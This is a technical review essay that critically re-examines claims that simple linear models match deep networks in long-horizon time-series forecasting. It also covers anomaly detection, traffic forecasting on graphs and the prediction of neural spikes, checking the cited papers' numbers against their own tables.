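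At horizon 96, the best linear model had a mean squared error of 0.140 on the electricity data, against 0.193 for FEDformer, the best Transformer. On road traffic, the errors were 0.410 and 0.587. On ETTh1, one of the hourly ETT datasets, they were nearly equal, at 0.374 and 0.376. The linear models were also much smaller and faster. With 96 steps of history and a horizon of 720, DLinear has about 140,000 parameters and makes a forecast in 0.4 milliseconds, while FEDformer has 20.7 million and takes 40.5 milliseconds.

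Zeng and colleagues write in their abstract that the linear models win "in all cases", and in their results section that they beat FEDformer by 20 to 50% in most cases. Their main results support the first claim only for NLinear, which has a lower error than every Transformer in all 36 settings. (Pyraformer's mean squared error of 1.420 on ILI appears to be an exception, but it must be a misprint, because a mean squared error can't be smaller than the square of the mean absolute error, which is given as 2.012.) Plain linear regression loses to FEDformer in three settings, and DLinear loses in one. The percentages use whichever of the three linear models had the lowest test error in each setting, which slightly favors the linear models. Even so, the margin reaches 20% in only 21 of the 36 settings, and on ETTh1 it ranges from 1% to 13%.

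### Unequal look-back windows

The linear models used 336 steps of history and the Transformers used 96. Zeng and colleagues explain in an appendix that linear models underfit with a short window, while these Transformers tend to overfit with a long one. When they tested windows from 24 to 720 steps, the Transformers' errors stayed flat or rose as the window grew, while the linear models' errors fell.

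Another of their appendix experiments, meant to test DLinear's trend splitting, happens to include its errors with 96 steps. These are the errors at horizon 96:

| Dataset | DLinear, 336 steps | DLinear, 96 steps | FEDformer, 96 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.194 | 0.193 |
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.650 | 0.587 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.196 | 0.217 |
| Exchange-Rate | 0.081 | 0.078 | 0.148 |
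| ETTh1 | 0.375 | 0.386 | 0.376 |
| ETTh2 | 0.289 | 0.295 | 0.346 |
| ETTm1 | 0.299 | 0.345 | 0.379 |
| ETTm2 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.203 |

Across these eight datasets and four horizons, DLinear with the same 96-step input window as FEDformer wins in 21 settings and loses in 11, so it no longer wins in "all cases". On road traffic at horizon 96, its 30% advantage becomes an 11% deficit.

Traffic has a weekly cycle of 168 hours, so a 96-hour window doesn't include the same hour last week, while a 336-hour window spans two full weeks. The Transformers could partly make up for a short window because they also received the time and date of each reading, which the linear models didn't. When Zeng and colleagues removed that input from Autoformer, its error on traffic at horizon 720 rose from 0.638 to 0.769.

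The same handicap shows up in another of their experiments, where plain linear regression has a higher error than FEDformer on ETTh1 at every horizon. Linear regression's error is 0.395 against FEDformer's 0.376 at 96 steps, and 0.520 against 0.468 at 720. These linear errors are close to those they report elsewhere for a 96-step window.

The unequal windows were fair if the question is which method forecasts best, because each method should then get the window that suits it, and 96 steps did suit the Transformers. In *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) list an error of 0.597 for FEDformer on traffic with 336 steps, no better than its 0.587 with 96. If the question is which architecture forecasts better from the same history, the headline margins are too large. The tuning was also uneven, since Zeng and colleagues ran the Transformers with their default settings.

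### Why the early Transformers did badly

In one of several diagnostic tests, Zeng and colleagues also simplified Informer in three stages, using 96 time steps of history throughout. They replaced its attention layers with linear layers, then removed everything except the input embedding and the linear layers, and finally kept a single linear layer. On Exchange-Rate at horizon 96, the error went from 0.847 to 1.003, then 0.173, then 0.084. On ETTh1 it fell at each stage, from 0.865 to 0.613, 0.454 and 0.400. They conclude that attention and the other modules are unnecessary on these benchmarks. That seems right for Informer, although replacing attention alone made the Exchange-Rate forecast worse at this horizon. The test doesn't show the same for FEDformer, which had a much lower error of 0.148 on the same Exchange-Rate task.

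On Exchange-Rate, repeating the last value gives an error of 0.081 at horizon 96, which is 45% below FEDformer's and lower than any other Transformer's. Zeng and colleagues give the advantage as "around 45%", but that holds only at horizon 96, and it shrinks to 38%, 34% and 31% at the longer ones. Exchange rates behave much like a random walk, for which the last value is the best forecast available. The stripped-down Informer, at 0.084, therefore did only about as well as a rule that learns nothing. DLinear ties with the rule at horizons 96 and 336 and clearly beats it only at 720 (0.643 against 0.823), and NLinear is worse than the rule at every horizon. The Exchange-Rate results are good evidence that the early Transformers overfitted, but not that linear models can forecast exchange rates.

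The shuffling test concerns the order of the inputs. Self-attention ignores order, since scrambling the inputs only scrambles the outputs in the same way, so a Transformer needs extra inputs that mark each position. Zeng and colleagues argue that this is tolerable for text, where a sentence with a few words swapped keeps most of its meaning, but not for a series of bare numbers. They scrambled the look-back window at random and measured how much the error grew, averaged over the four horizons:

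| Increase in error after shuffling | Exchange-Rate | ETTh1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 27.3% | 81.1% |
| FEDformer | −0.1% | 73.3% |
| Autoformer | 0.1% | 56.9% |
| Informer | −0.1% | 2.0% |

On Exchange-Rate, the Transformers forecast equally well when the order of the input was scrambled, so they can't have been relying on which value came last, even though the last value holds nearly all the information. On ETTh1, which has clear daily patterns, FEDformer and Autoformer depended on order almost as much as the linear model did. The test is therefore strong evidence against Informer, but it counts against the other two only on some datasets. Zeng and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and attribute FEDformer's and Autoformer's sensitivity to order to the classical forecasting ideas built into them.

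They also tested whether the Transformers were short of data. FEDformer's error on traffic forecasts at horizon 96 was 0.587 when trained on the full training set and 0.568 when trained on only one year of readings, although the full set is about 40% larger. This suggests that more of the same data would not have made it competitive, though both training sets are tiny compared with those used for language models.

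### PatchTST and iTransformer

Nie and colleagues replied within months with PatchTST, a Transformer that, like the linear models, processes each series separately with the same weights and uses a long history, in its case 336 or 512 steps. PatchTST adds patching, which cuts the history into overlapping pieces 16 steps long, one starting every 8 steps, so that attention compares pieces instead of single time steps. Patching reduces a window of 336 steps to 42 pieces, which cut training time on the traffic dataset from 10,040 seconds to 464.

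In the PatchTST case study on traffic at horizon 96, FEDformer, which mixes all the series together, had an error of 0.597. A Transformer that handled each series separately, without patches, got 0.518 with 96 steps of history and 0.397 with 336. Patching reduced the error to 0.367, and pretraining the model to fill in missing pieces reduced it to 0.349. DLinear, with the same 336 steps, had an error of 0.410. Most of PatchTST's improvement over FEDformer therefore comes from handling series separately and using a longer window, which the linear models already did. PatchTST's error is about 10% lower than DLinear's without pretraining and 15% lower with it.

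Nie and colleagues ran three older Transformers with six different input windows and kept the best result each time. PatchTST's error was still about 21% lower overall. They claim only that PatchTST beats DLinear "in general", most clearly on ILI and on the three large datasets (weather, traffic and electricity). The advantage on the large datasets makes sense, because a flexible model needs data to learn anything beyond a weighted sum.

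iTransformer, from 2024, uses attention in the other direction. Each whole series becomes one element, and attention compares series with each other, so the model can use one road sensor to predict another. Its designers reported it as the best model of its time, partly thanks to how they counted. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, worked out that iTransformer had the lowest squared error in 33.3% of the individual settings. Its share became 71.4% after its designers averaged over horizons and merged the four ETT datasets into one. The designers justified the merger by the similarity of the four, which is reasonable, but it removed datasets on which iTransformer did badly.

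### How large the lead over linear models is

Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025), in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, re-ran the newer models on seven of the nine datasets, tuning the look-back window for each between 96 and 720 steps. PatchTST ranked best of ten model variants, with an average rank of 2.14, and DLinear was in the middle at 5.43. iTransformer ran out of memory on the traffic dataset, and on the other six it and DLinear each beat the other three times.

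PatchTST beat DLinear on all seven datasets, by anything from 0.2% on ETTh1 to 28% on ETTh2. But some of these margins say more about the linear baseline than about PatchTST. The table compares the re-test with the errors that Zeng and colleagues published in 2022, averaged over the four horizons:

| Dataset | NLinear (2022) | DLinear (2022) | DLinear (2025 re-test) | PatchTST (2025 re-test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
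| ETTh1 | 0.413 | 0.423 | 0.423 | 0.422 |
| ETTh2 | 0.343 | 0.431 | 0.507 | 0.365 |
| ETTm1 | 0.366 | 0.357 | 0.359 | 0.356 |
| ETTm2 | 0.258 | 0.267 | 0.289 | 0.258 |
| Electricity | 0.169 | 0.166 | 0.162 | 0.159 |
| Traffic | 0.433 | 0.434 | 0.426 | 0.388 |
| Weather | 0.254 | 0.246 | 0.289 | 0.245 |

On the weather data and on ETTh2, the re-test's tuned DLinear is more than 17% worse than the untuned DLinear from 2022. Part of the difference may come from the test code, since Abdelmalak and colleagues scored every test point and some earlier software drops the last few. Even so, a tuned baseline should not be that much worse than its published score. The choice of DLinear as the baseline matters too. PatchTST normalises every window in the same way as RLinear, but DLinear does not. NLinear, which at least subtracts the last value, has a lower error on ETTh2 than PatchTST.

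Taking the best linear number in each row favors the linear models, and the experiments differ enough that gaps of one or two percent are not meaningful. Allowing for this, PatchTST clearly leads only on traffic, where it is about 9% better. I would add weather, because Brigato and colleagues got 0.225 from PatchTST there, compared with a respectable 0.244 from DLinear.

Brigato and colleagues ran a broader test of DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer and two newer models, TimeMixer and TimeXer, whose designers had reported wins in 81 to 94% of settings by squared error. They trained over 3,500 networks on 14 datasets, with 40 tuning trials for each model and look-back windows of 96 to 512 steps. If the five models were equally good, each would have an expected average rank of 3. DLinear's average rank was 3.21, and the other four models had average ranks between 2.93 and 3.00.

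They then showed how easily a small change in the set-up can produce a winner. Averaged over all the datasets (leaving out TimeMixer, which failed to converge on Exchange-Rate), iTransformer leads with an error of 0.57, against 0.71 to 0.80 for the others. Without MotorImagery, a medical dataset, the four models lie between 0.48 and 0.51. On six of the standard datasets, the winner depends on which horizon is left out. It is TimeXer without 96 or 192, DLinear without 336, and iTransformer without 720. The DLinear win looks like an accident. The averages imply that its error was about 0.68 at horizon 336 and 0.47 at 720, whereas error normally grows with the horizon, so a bad run at 336 may be responsible.

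They used a Friedman test to check whether the models' average ranks differed by more than chance would produce. They added a sixth model of their own, a cross between iTransformer and PatchTST, and the test gave a p-value of 0.95. This is no evidence of a difference, but the test is weak. With 14 datasets, one model has to beat another on about 11 for a pairwise comparison to be significant, so a 9 to 5 advantage would not be detected. Ranks also ignore the size of a win. On MotorImagery, for example, iTransformer's error was 1.69 and DLinear's was 4.59. In 2026 Brigato and colleagues extended the study to eight models and about 5,000 networks, and again found that small changes to the set-up shift the rankings.

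Their paper also documents the opposite of the 2022 problem. To keep comparisons fair, the maintainers of a popular software library gave every model 96 steps of history, although Zeng and colleagues had warned that linear models need more. DLinear's error on the weather data at horizon 96 is about 0.196 in papers that use this setting and 0.176 in papers that tune the history length. Brigato and colleagues got 0.168 with their own tuning, 15% below their untuned result.

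### What the standard datasets can show

Several of the nine datasets are too small or too similar to distinguish between good models. ILI has 966 time steps and Exchange-Rate has 7,588. Four of the nine are ETT datasets that cover the same two years, two sampled hourly and two every 15 minutes.

Abdelmalak and colleagues add that the series within each dataset do little to predict each other. They tested this with Granger causality, which compares a regression on a series' own past with one that also includes another series' past. The resulting F-score is about 1 when the second series adds nothing. With 96 lags, it averaged 1.40 on the standard datasets and 88.5 on simulated physical and biological systems such as a double pendulum. The standard benchmarks therefore have few strong links between series for a model like iTransformer, which is built to exploit them.

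DLinear did badly on six of the simulated systems, all chaotic. It was the worst of ten variants on five of them, and its error was 45 to 118% higher than that of Crossformer, a Transformer that uses links between series. The variables in these systems affect one another, and a weighted sum of one variable's own past can't capture that. Zeng and colleagues had limited their conclusion to the existing benchmarks and expected long-term forecasting to work only for series with a clear trend and cycle, so these results show the limits of their claim more than they contradict it. A vector autoregression would have been a useful baseline here, since it is linear and does use the other series.

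Hankemeier and Schilling (2025), in *Tailored Architectures for Time Series Forecasting*, also use artificial data, because many different models score alike on the usual benchmarks. They generate series with known properties, such as a fixed or slowly changing cycle, so that researchers can see which design handles which property.

Others object to the way researchers score forecasts. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, ask what has improved when a model cuts the mean squared error by 0.003. They note that a forecast that deliberately smooths over a few outliers scores worse than one that follows them, even if a planner would prefer the smoother forecast. They want papers to report errors for each window and to check whether forecasts preserve trends and seasonal patterns. These checks would help readers, but they would not settle whether Transformers beat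 linear models, which are fairly good at predicting trends and cycles.

### The contest in late 2026

Researchers now mostly ask which parts of a forecasting model matter, rather than whether Transformers work at all. *Are Self-Attentions Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* describes CATS, a model that removes self-attention and keeps only cross-attention, which links each future step to the relevant parts of the input window. The paper reports lower errors with fewer parameters. In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) argue that choices papers treat as implementation details, such as whether all series share the same weights, can affect results more than the type of network does. They propose that every new model come with a card listing such choices. The PatchTST case study fits their argument,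 since its largest gains came from processing each series separately and using a longer window.

Researchers still test new models on the old benchmarks. *Revisiting Identity and Spectra Dispersion in Media-Bridged Time Series Forecasting* (October 2026) reports errors between about 0.168 and 0.187 on ETTm2 at horizon 96 for models from 2023 to 2026. DLinear's error in 2022 was 0.167 with 336 steps of history and 0.183 with 96. If the newer models used 96 steps, as is common in such tables, the best of them has an error 8% lower than DLinear's with the same history. But a forecaster free to choose the history length would have done as well with DLinear in 2022.

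## Linear autoregression in anomaly detection, traffic forecasting and neural recordings

The long-horizon benchmarks suit linear models because many of their series repeat steady daily or weekly cycles. In 2026, three groups tried linear autoregression on other tasks. It did about as well as the best deep networks at detecting anomalies, had mixed results forecasting linked series such as road-sensor readings, and failed almost completely at predicting the firing of neurons.

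### Detecting anomalies by forecast error

Anomaly detection means finding the stretches of a time series where something went wrong, such as a failing server or a faulty spacecraft sensor. A detector gives every time step a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Yugay and colleagues get the score from a linear forecast. They fit ordinary least squares to the lag matrix, predict each step from the steps before it, and square the error:

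$$s_t = \|y_t - W^\top x_t\|^2$$

Here $x_t$ holds a constant and the values in the look-back window. For datasets with many series, they also use reduced-rank regression, which builds all the forecasts from a few shared patterns.

They compared the linear score with 21 other detectors, most of them neural networks, on six collections of single series. (They write that there are five, but their results include a sixth.) They also compared it with six neural networks on five multivariate datasets: SMD and PSM (company servers), MSL and SMAP (NASA spacecraft telemetry), and SWAT (a water treatment testbed).

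Their main metric is point-adjusted F1. Ordinary F1 combines precision (the share of flagged steps that are anomalous) with recall (the share of anomalous steps that the detector flags). Point adjustment can greatly inflate this score, because it counts every step of an anomaly as detected if the detector flags any one of them. Suppose a series has 10,000 steps and one anomaly that lasts 1,000 steps. A detector that flags 50 steps at random will place about 5 inside the anomaly, for an ordinary F1 of about 0.01. After point adjustment, it has 1,000 correct steps and 45 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.98.

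This happens on benchmarks too. *Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2024) reports that random predictions beat nearly every method on point-adjusted F1. Yugay and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add stricter metrics. The strictest, which I'll call the event score, counts each anomaly once and requires an alarm within five steps of its start. On NAB, a collection that includes cloud-server measurements, the linear model has a point-adjusted F1 of 0.998 but an event score of 0.117.

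On the single series, the method that comes closest to the linear model is KAN-AD, a compact neural network from 2024. By point-adjusted F1, each scores higher on three of the six collections, and KAN-AD has the higher average, 0.956 against 0.940. By event score, the linear model scores higher on four of five collections, with an average of 0.670 against 0.647. I left out the sixth, UCR, because its event scores repeat those of another collection for most methods, which must be a copying error. Yugay and colleagues write that the linear model "consistently" outperforms deep detectors, which is fair for most of them, but the comparison with KAN-AD is closer to a tie.

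The margins are larger on the multivariate data:

| Dataset | Reduced-rank regression, adjusted F1 | Best neural network, adjusted F1 | Reduced-rank regression, event score | Best neural network, event score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMD | 0.900 | 0.752 | 0.323 | 0.078 |
| MSL | 0.915 | 0.875 | 0.067 | 0.087 |
| SMAP | 0.772 | 0.952 | 0.109 | 0.108 |
| SWAT | 0.973 | 0.931 | 0.136 | 0.047 |
| PSM | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.354 | 0.136 |

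On SMAP, both linear models have a lower adjusted F1 than all six networks. But their event scores are narrowly the highest, so their lower F1 may come partly from the metric. On MSL and SMAP, no method has an event score above 0.11, so none would be much use to an operator who needs a prompt alarm.

The tuning favoured the linear model, whereas baselines are usually tuned less than the models they are compared with. Yugay and colleagues list the best window, rank, scaling and differencing for each multivariate dataset, but they ran the rival models with the settings recommended in those models' own papers. The window length, at least, matters little, since the linear model's average score barely changed between 16 and 128 steps.

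They credit the exact least-squares solution for the gains, because two linear models trained by gradient descent did worse. On the Yahoo collection, for example, DLinear has an adjusted F1 of 0.785, compared with 0.970 for the exact solution. But Toner and Darlow found only small differences between exact and trained solutions in forecasting, so some of this gap probably has other causes, such as different windows.

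### Checks with stricter metrics

The best evidence for the linear model comes from a larger benchmark, TSB-AD, whose official evaluation set has 350 single series and 180 multivariate ones. Its main metric is VUS-PR, which *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) describes as combining precision and recall over all thresholds, with a small allowance for slightly early or late alarms. Among the methods that Yugay and colleagues compared, ordinary least squares ranked first on single series with isolated anomalous points, and reduced-rank regression ranked first on the multivariate series. The linear model ranked lower on anomalies that last for a stretch of time.

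Random detectors rarely score well on VUS-PR, even with many attempts. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, ran random detectors on 250 series and counted how often they came within 10% of the best of six real detectors. By VUS-PR, this happened on 2% of the series with one attempt and on 8% with the best of 41 attempts. By VUS-ROC, a related metric based on the ROC curve, it rose from 4% to 60%. Anomalies are rare, so a random detector's precision stays close to zero however many times one runs it, but its area under the ROC curve varies a lot by chance.

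Alves, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection*, compared a deep recurrent model with principal component analysis, a linear method that flags data it can't rebuild from a few main patterns. They ran both 100 times on each of the 28 machines in SMD, with the same thresholds. The two performed comparably, and the linear method could score higher without point adjustment.

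Linear autoregression did less well in Wei, Li and colleagues' (2026) *Benchmarking Inductive Biases for Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, where it wasn't among the top two of ten detectors by average VUS-ROC. However, this was a very different model, with only eight lags and each series treated separately, whereas Yugay and colleagues used windows of 32 to 256 steps and let every series help to predict the others.

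The linear model is also small and fast. Yugay and colleagues report that it takes up 0.02 megabytes and runs inference in 3.35 seconds, against 73.65 seconds for Anomaly Transformer, a well-known deep detector. FITS, which is also linear, took 31.46 seconds, so the timings probably depend on the software as well as the models.

### The Gaussian-process argument

Yugay and colleagues also explain why such a simple score can work. They assume that the anomaly-free series is a stationary Gaussian process, which means any set of its values follows a joint normal distribution and the covariance between two values depends only on how far apart they are in time. The covariance can have almost any form, including a periodic one.

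A natural anomaly score is how improbable the new value is, given the last $h$ values. For a Gaussian process, that conditional distribution is normal with mean $m_t$ and variance $\sigma_h^2$, where (taking the process mean as zero)

$$m_t = \mathbf{k}_h^\top K_h^{-1}\, \mathbf{y}_{t-h:t-1}$$

The matrix $K_h$ holds the covariances among the values in the window, and $\mathbf{k}_h$ holds their covariances with the new value. The score is the negative log-probability:

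$$-\log p(y_t) = \frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma_h^2) + \frac{(y_t - m_t)^2}{2\sigma_h^2}$$

Covariances depend only on time gaps, so $K_h$ and $\mathbf{k}_h$ are the same at every time step. The mean $m_t$ is therefore a weighted sum of past values with fixed weights, $K_h^{-1}\mathbf{k}_h$, and the variance is constant. Ranking time steps by improbability is then the same as ranking them by $(y_t - m_t)^2$, the squared error of a linear forecast. Least squares estimates these weights from data, with $X^\top X$ and $X^\top Y$ in place of $K_h$ and $\mathbf{k}_h$.

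For example, suppose a process has mean 0, variance 1 and a covariance of 0.8 between neighbouring values. With one lag, the forecast after a value of 1 is 0.8, and the conditional variance is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, a standard deviation of 0.6. If the next value is −1, it is only one standard deviation from the long-run mean, so a simple threshold would miss it. The linear score catches it because it is 1.8, or three conditional standard deviations, below the forecast.

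The linear score is right for stationary Gaussian processes, but real series can break these assumptions. If the noise varies over time, the same squared error may be normal in a busy hour and anomalous in a quiet one. If the series has nonlinear dynamics, the best forecast isn't a weighted sum of past values. With several series, the reduction also requires their forecast errors to be uncorrelated and equally large. Otherwise one noisy sensor can dominate the total score.

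Anomalies can also build up over many steps without any one step being surprising. Once such an anomaly begins, its values enter the look-back window, and the forecast starts to follow it. Yugay and colleagues' event scores for different types of anomaly, on single series, fit this account:

| Type of anomaly | Linear model | KAN-AD |
|---|---|---|
| Value extreme for the whole series | 0.609 | 0.593 |
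| Value odd only in its context | 0.918 | 0.909 |
| Changed seasonal pattern | 0.383 | 0.365 |
| Changed trend | 0.253 | 0.306 |
| Changed shape | 0.479 | 0.771 |

The linear model does slightly better on isolated points and seasonal changes, but far worse on changes of shape. An engineer can use it to detect sudden spikes without losing accuracy, but should probably use a network to detect a deformed heartbeat.

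### Forecasting on graphs

Some datasets consist of linked series, such as readings from traffic sensors on connected roads. Graph neural networks forecast each series, or node, from its own past and its neighbours' data. A separate linear model for each node ignores the neighbours, so comparing the two suggests how much the links help. Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on nine popular datasets in *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*.

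Three of the datasets are not about traffic. Chickenpox has weekly case counts for 20 nodes over 522 weeks. PedalMe has weekly deliveries for 15 nodes over 36 weeks, and WikiMaths has daily page views for 1,068 nodes over 731 days. Models predict one step ahead from a window of four weeks or eight days. The ARIMA models could use no lags from outside that window. These are the mean squared errors on the last tenth of each dataset:

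| Model | Chickenpox | PedalMe | WikiMaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.827 | 1.676 | 0.479 |
| ARIMA with Fourier terms | 0.728 | 1.556 | 0.470 |
| GConvGRU (graph network) | 0.779 | 1.372 | 0.443 |
| Graph WaveNet (graph network) | 0.799 | 1.424 | 0.431 |
| TDE-GNN (graph network) | 0.782 | 0.714 | 0.565 |
| LSTM (recurrent network, no graph) | 0.825 | 1.405 | 0.504 |

On Chickenpox, ARIMA with Fourier terms beats all three graph networks in the table, but plain ARIMA loses to all of them. The Fourier terms describe a yearly cycle, which a model can't infer from a four-week window, and most of the graph networks didn't receive them. The fairest comparison is with TDE-GNN, which did, and ARIMA with Fourier terms has 7% lower error.

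On WikiMaths, Graph WaveNet beats the better of the two ARIMA models by 8%, but TDE-GNN has a much higher error than both. The choice of graph network therefore matters more than the choice between graph networks and ARIMA.

ARIMA's error on PedalMe is more than twice TDE-GNN's, but the test set is a tenth of 36 weeks, and three or four weeks are too few to conclude much. The data have been rescaled to a variance of about 1, so if the test weeks resemble the rest, always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. Every model except TDE-GNN has an error well above that. Martin and colleagues don't include this trivial predictor in the table. Including it would have shown whether the other models learned anything.

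For traffic, models receive an hour of readings, taken every five minutes, and predict the next hour. METR-LA and PEMS-BAY record speeds, and the four other datasets record the flow of vehicles. The linear model is a direct autoregression on 12 lags, with separate weights for each sensor and a ridge penalty tuned on validation data. These are the mean absolute errors, with published results for the neural networks:

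| Dataset | Autoregression | Autoregression with time of day | STID (no graph) | Best graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 4.10 | 3.75 | 3.12 | 2.88 |
| PEMS-BAY | 2.25 | 2.07 | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| PEMS03 | 21.60 | 17.08 | 15.33 | 14.59 |
| PEMS04 | 27.79 | 22.01 | 18.35 | 18.32 |
| PEMS07 | 31.54 | 24.52 | 19.61 | 19.49 |
| PEMS08 | 22.42 | 17.90 | 14.21 | 14.10 |

Adding the time of day as Fourier terms cuts the linear model's error by 8 to 9% on traffic speeds and 20 to 22% on traffic flows. Its error is still 17 to 36% higher than the best graph network's, so neural networks are clearly better here.

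The graph networks beat the linear model, but this is much weaker evidence that the graphs themselves help. STID, a plain feed-forward network, is given the sensor's identity, the time of day and the day of the week, but not how the sensors connect. It closes 70 to 99% of the gap between the linear model and the best graph network. Some of the linear model's remaining deficit may come from its inputs, which don't include the day of the week. On another traffic dataset, Miao and colleagues' linear model improved a lot when they replaced daily averages with weekly ones.

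### Differenced benchmark data

Martin and colleagues also found a problem with the Chickenpox and PedalMe data. PyTorch Geometric Temporal, the library that distributes both datasets, supplies week-to-week changes instead of the original values. Differencing is a normal step inside an ARIMA model, but here it happens before any model receives the data.

Differencing weakens slow movements and amplifies fast ones. It multiplies the power of a wave with frequency $\omega$ (in radians per time step) by

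$$4\sin^2(\omega/2)$$

A yearly cycle in weekly data has $\omega = 2\pi/52$, so its power is multiplied by about 0.015, while the power of a series that alternates every week is multiplied by 4. The yearly pattern, which is the most predictable thing about chickenpox, therefore nearly disappears into the noise.

Differencing the target doesn't make it harder to predict, because last week's count is known and an error of 10 cases in the predicted change is also an error of 10 cases in the predicted count. But a network given only four weekly changes has no information about whether the current level is high or low, which it needs to predict a return to normal.

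When Martin and colleagues trained on the original values instead of the differenced ones, ARIMA with Fourier terms still had the lowest error, at 0.510, but the best graph network was now only 3% behind, at 0.525. Several graph networks that had done very badly on the differenced data now did reasonably well. A3T-GCN's error, for example, went from 29% above plain ARIMA's to 2% above it. Errors on the two versions of the data are on different scales, so they can only be compared within a version.

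The gap between training and test error, relative to training error, was also larger on the differenced data for all eleven graph networks they tested, but slightly smaller for the two ARIMA models. Their text gives the count as 12 of 13 models, which doesn't match their figures. They recommend that future papers use the original values. Comparing a new graph network with ARIMA on the library's version would have unfairly favored ARIMA.

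### Training a network on what the linear model misses

A linear model can also be the first stage of a larger one. In residual forecasting, a linear model makes a forecast $\hat{y}^A$, a network learns to predict that forecast's error $\hat{e}$, and the final forecast is the sum:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \hat{y}^{A}_{t+h} + \hat{e}_{t+h}$$

Martin and colleagues gave each network the linear model's past errors and its next prediction. This should help if the network's only difficulty is learning simple linear patterns, because the linear model has already captured them.

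On Chickenpox, an LSTM alone has an error of 0.825, close to plain ARIMA's 0.827. An LSTM on top of ARIMA with Fourier terms gets 0.713, the best result in the study. But the linear stage alone gets 0.728, so adding the network reduces the error by only about 2%. The graph network GConvGRU gains nothing from plain ARIMA residuals, but its error falls from 0.779 to 0.722 with the Fourier version. Most of the benefit comes from the yearly cycle, which the network could have received as an input. On PedalMe, the linear stage makes both networks worse.

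In traffic forecasting, adding the linear stage to Graph WaveNet reduced its published error by 1 to 5% on the four flow datasets, with the largest reduction on PEMS08 (from 14.67 to 13.95). It didn't help on the two speed datasets. Martin and colleagues write that the combined models consistently beat the others on the flow data, but D²STGNN, a published graph network, is better on PEMS04 and PEMS07.

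Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Operators Need Deep Learning to Forecast Shared-Bike Demand Around Metro Stations?*, ran a stricter version of this test. They forecast hourly bike trips at 342 stations in Shanghai from 20 days of data. Their statistical model, which is not an autoregression, multiplies each station's usual pattern for the time of day by a factor for how busy recent hours have been. They then started an LSTM from exactly this forecast, so that training would change the forecast only if it could improve it.

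The network barely reduced the mean absolute error, from 1.068 to 1.064, and in six of nine runs its best version came within the first three passes through the data. An LSTM trained from scratch got 1.072. Averaging the LSTM's forecasts with those of the statistical model gave 1.036, a 3% improvement, but part of this came from cancelling a bias, as the LSTM's forecasts added up to only 76% of the actual trips. Twenty days is very little data for a neural network, so the same test on a year of trips might come out differently.

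### Predicting neural spikes

In neuroscience, the linear baseline lost badly on the benchmark introduced in *SpikeProphecy* (Minnick, Geng and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark uses recordings of mouse brains, in which probes pick up the electrical spikes of hundreds of neurons at once. The task is to predict how many times each neuron will fire in the next 50 milliseconds, given the counts from the last 500 milliseconds. The main comparison covers 39 recording sessions and 27,212 neurons.

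The headline score is the correlation between predicted and actual counts for each neuron, averaged with more weight on neurons whose activity varies more:

| Model | Weighted correlation | Correlation for total activity | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba (best network) | 0.500 | 0.756 | 0.283 |
| Spiking network (worst network) | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.301 |
| Linear, all neurons, tuned penalty | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.813 |
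| Linear, each neuron's own past | 0.001 | 0.150 | 0.253 |
| Repeating the last count | −0.003 | 0.030 | 0.260 |
| Training average | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.350 |

With the training average as the trivial predictor, the best linear model has a simple baseline strength of 0.023/0.500, or about 0.05.

Several controls make it hard to attribute this to a careless baseline. All the models predict the same neurons from the same 500 milliseconds of history. Minnick and colleagues split each recording into consecutive blocks of time, because neighbouring 50-millisecond bins are similar and a random split would leak information from the training data into the test data. They included two trivial predictors and two kinds of linear model, one that uses only a neuron's own past and one that uses the past of every neuron in the session.

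The second kind of linear model has about 7,000 weights per neuron. With a weak ridge penalty, it fitted the training data perfectly (a correlation of 1.000) but scored −0.015 on later data. To reduce this overfitting, they tuned the penalty separately for each session, using the same validation data that they used for scoring. This gave the linear model an advantage, but it still reached only 0.023.

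The size of the gap depends on the metric. It is about 20-fold by weighted correlation but sixfold when every neuron counts equally, with Mamba averaging 0.167 and the tuned linear model 0.027. The linear model that uses each neuron's own past has the lowest mean absolute error of all the models, at 0.253. However, most 50-millisecond bins contain no spikes, so even useless predictions of nearly zero everywhere give a low absolute error. The tuned model's high error of 0.813 is partly an artefact, because Minnick and colleagues passed its predictions through a function that keeps them positive, which raised them all.

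The networks' advantage is also short-lived. In iterated forecasts, the five best networks' correlation for individual neurons falls towards zero after about ten steps, or half a second.

A linear model might still do better than 0.023. In 32 of the 39 sessions, tuning picked the strongest penalty available, so a stronger one might have worked better. Nobody tried reduced-rank regression, which would need far fewer weights. The deep networks do something similar by compressing the activity of all the neurons into 256 internal values.

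The linear model's perfect training fit is also odd. A two-hour recording contains 144,000 bins of 50 milliseconds, and a linear model with 7,000 weights can't fit that many exactly, so it must have been trained on far fewer. If the networks were trained on more, the comparison was less equal than it looks.

It's also surprising that the networks predict the neurons' total activity with a correlation of 0.756, when repeating the last total gives 0.030 and a linear model of the whole population gives 0.143. Brain activity may be that nonlinear. But a reduced-rank baseline on the full recordings could check this with little compute, and I would want to see it before relying on the size of the gap.

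### What separates the three outcomes

One difference is how much the next value depends on the recent past of the same series. Martin and colleagues found that in all nine graph datasets, a node's next value was more strongly correlated with its own past than with its neighbours' past, so an autoregression's inputs already contain most of the usable signal. In the neural recordings, a neuron's last count is almost no help in predicting its next one, and any signal is spread thinly across hundreds of other neurons. A linear model needs thousands of weights to use that signal, and with that many weights ordinary least squares fits noise.

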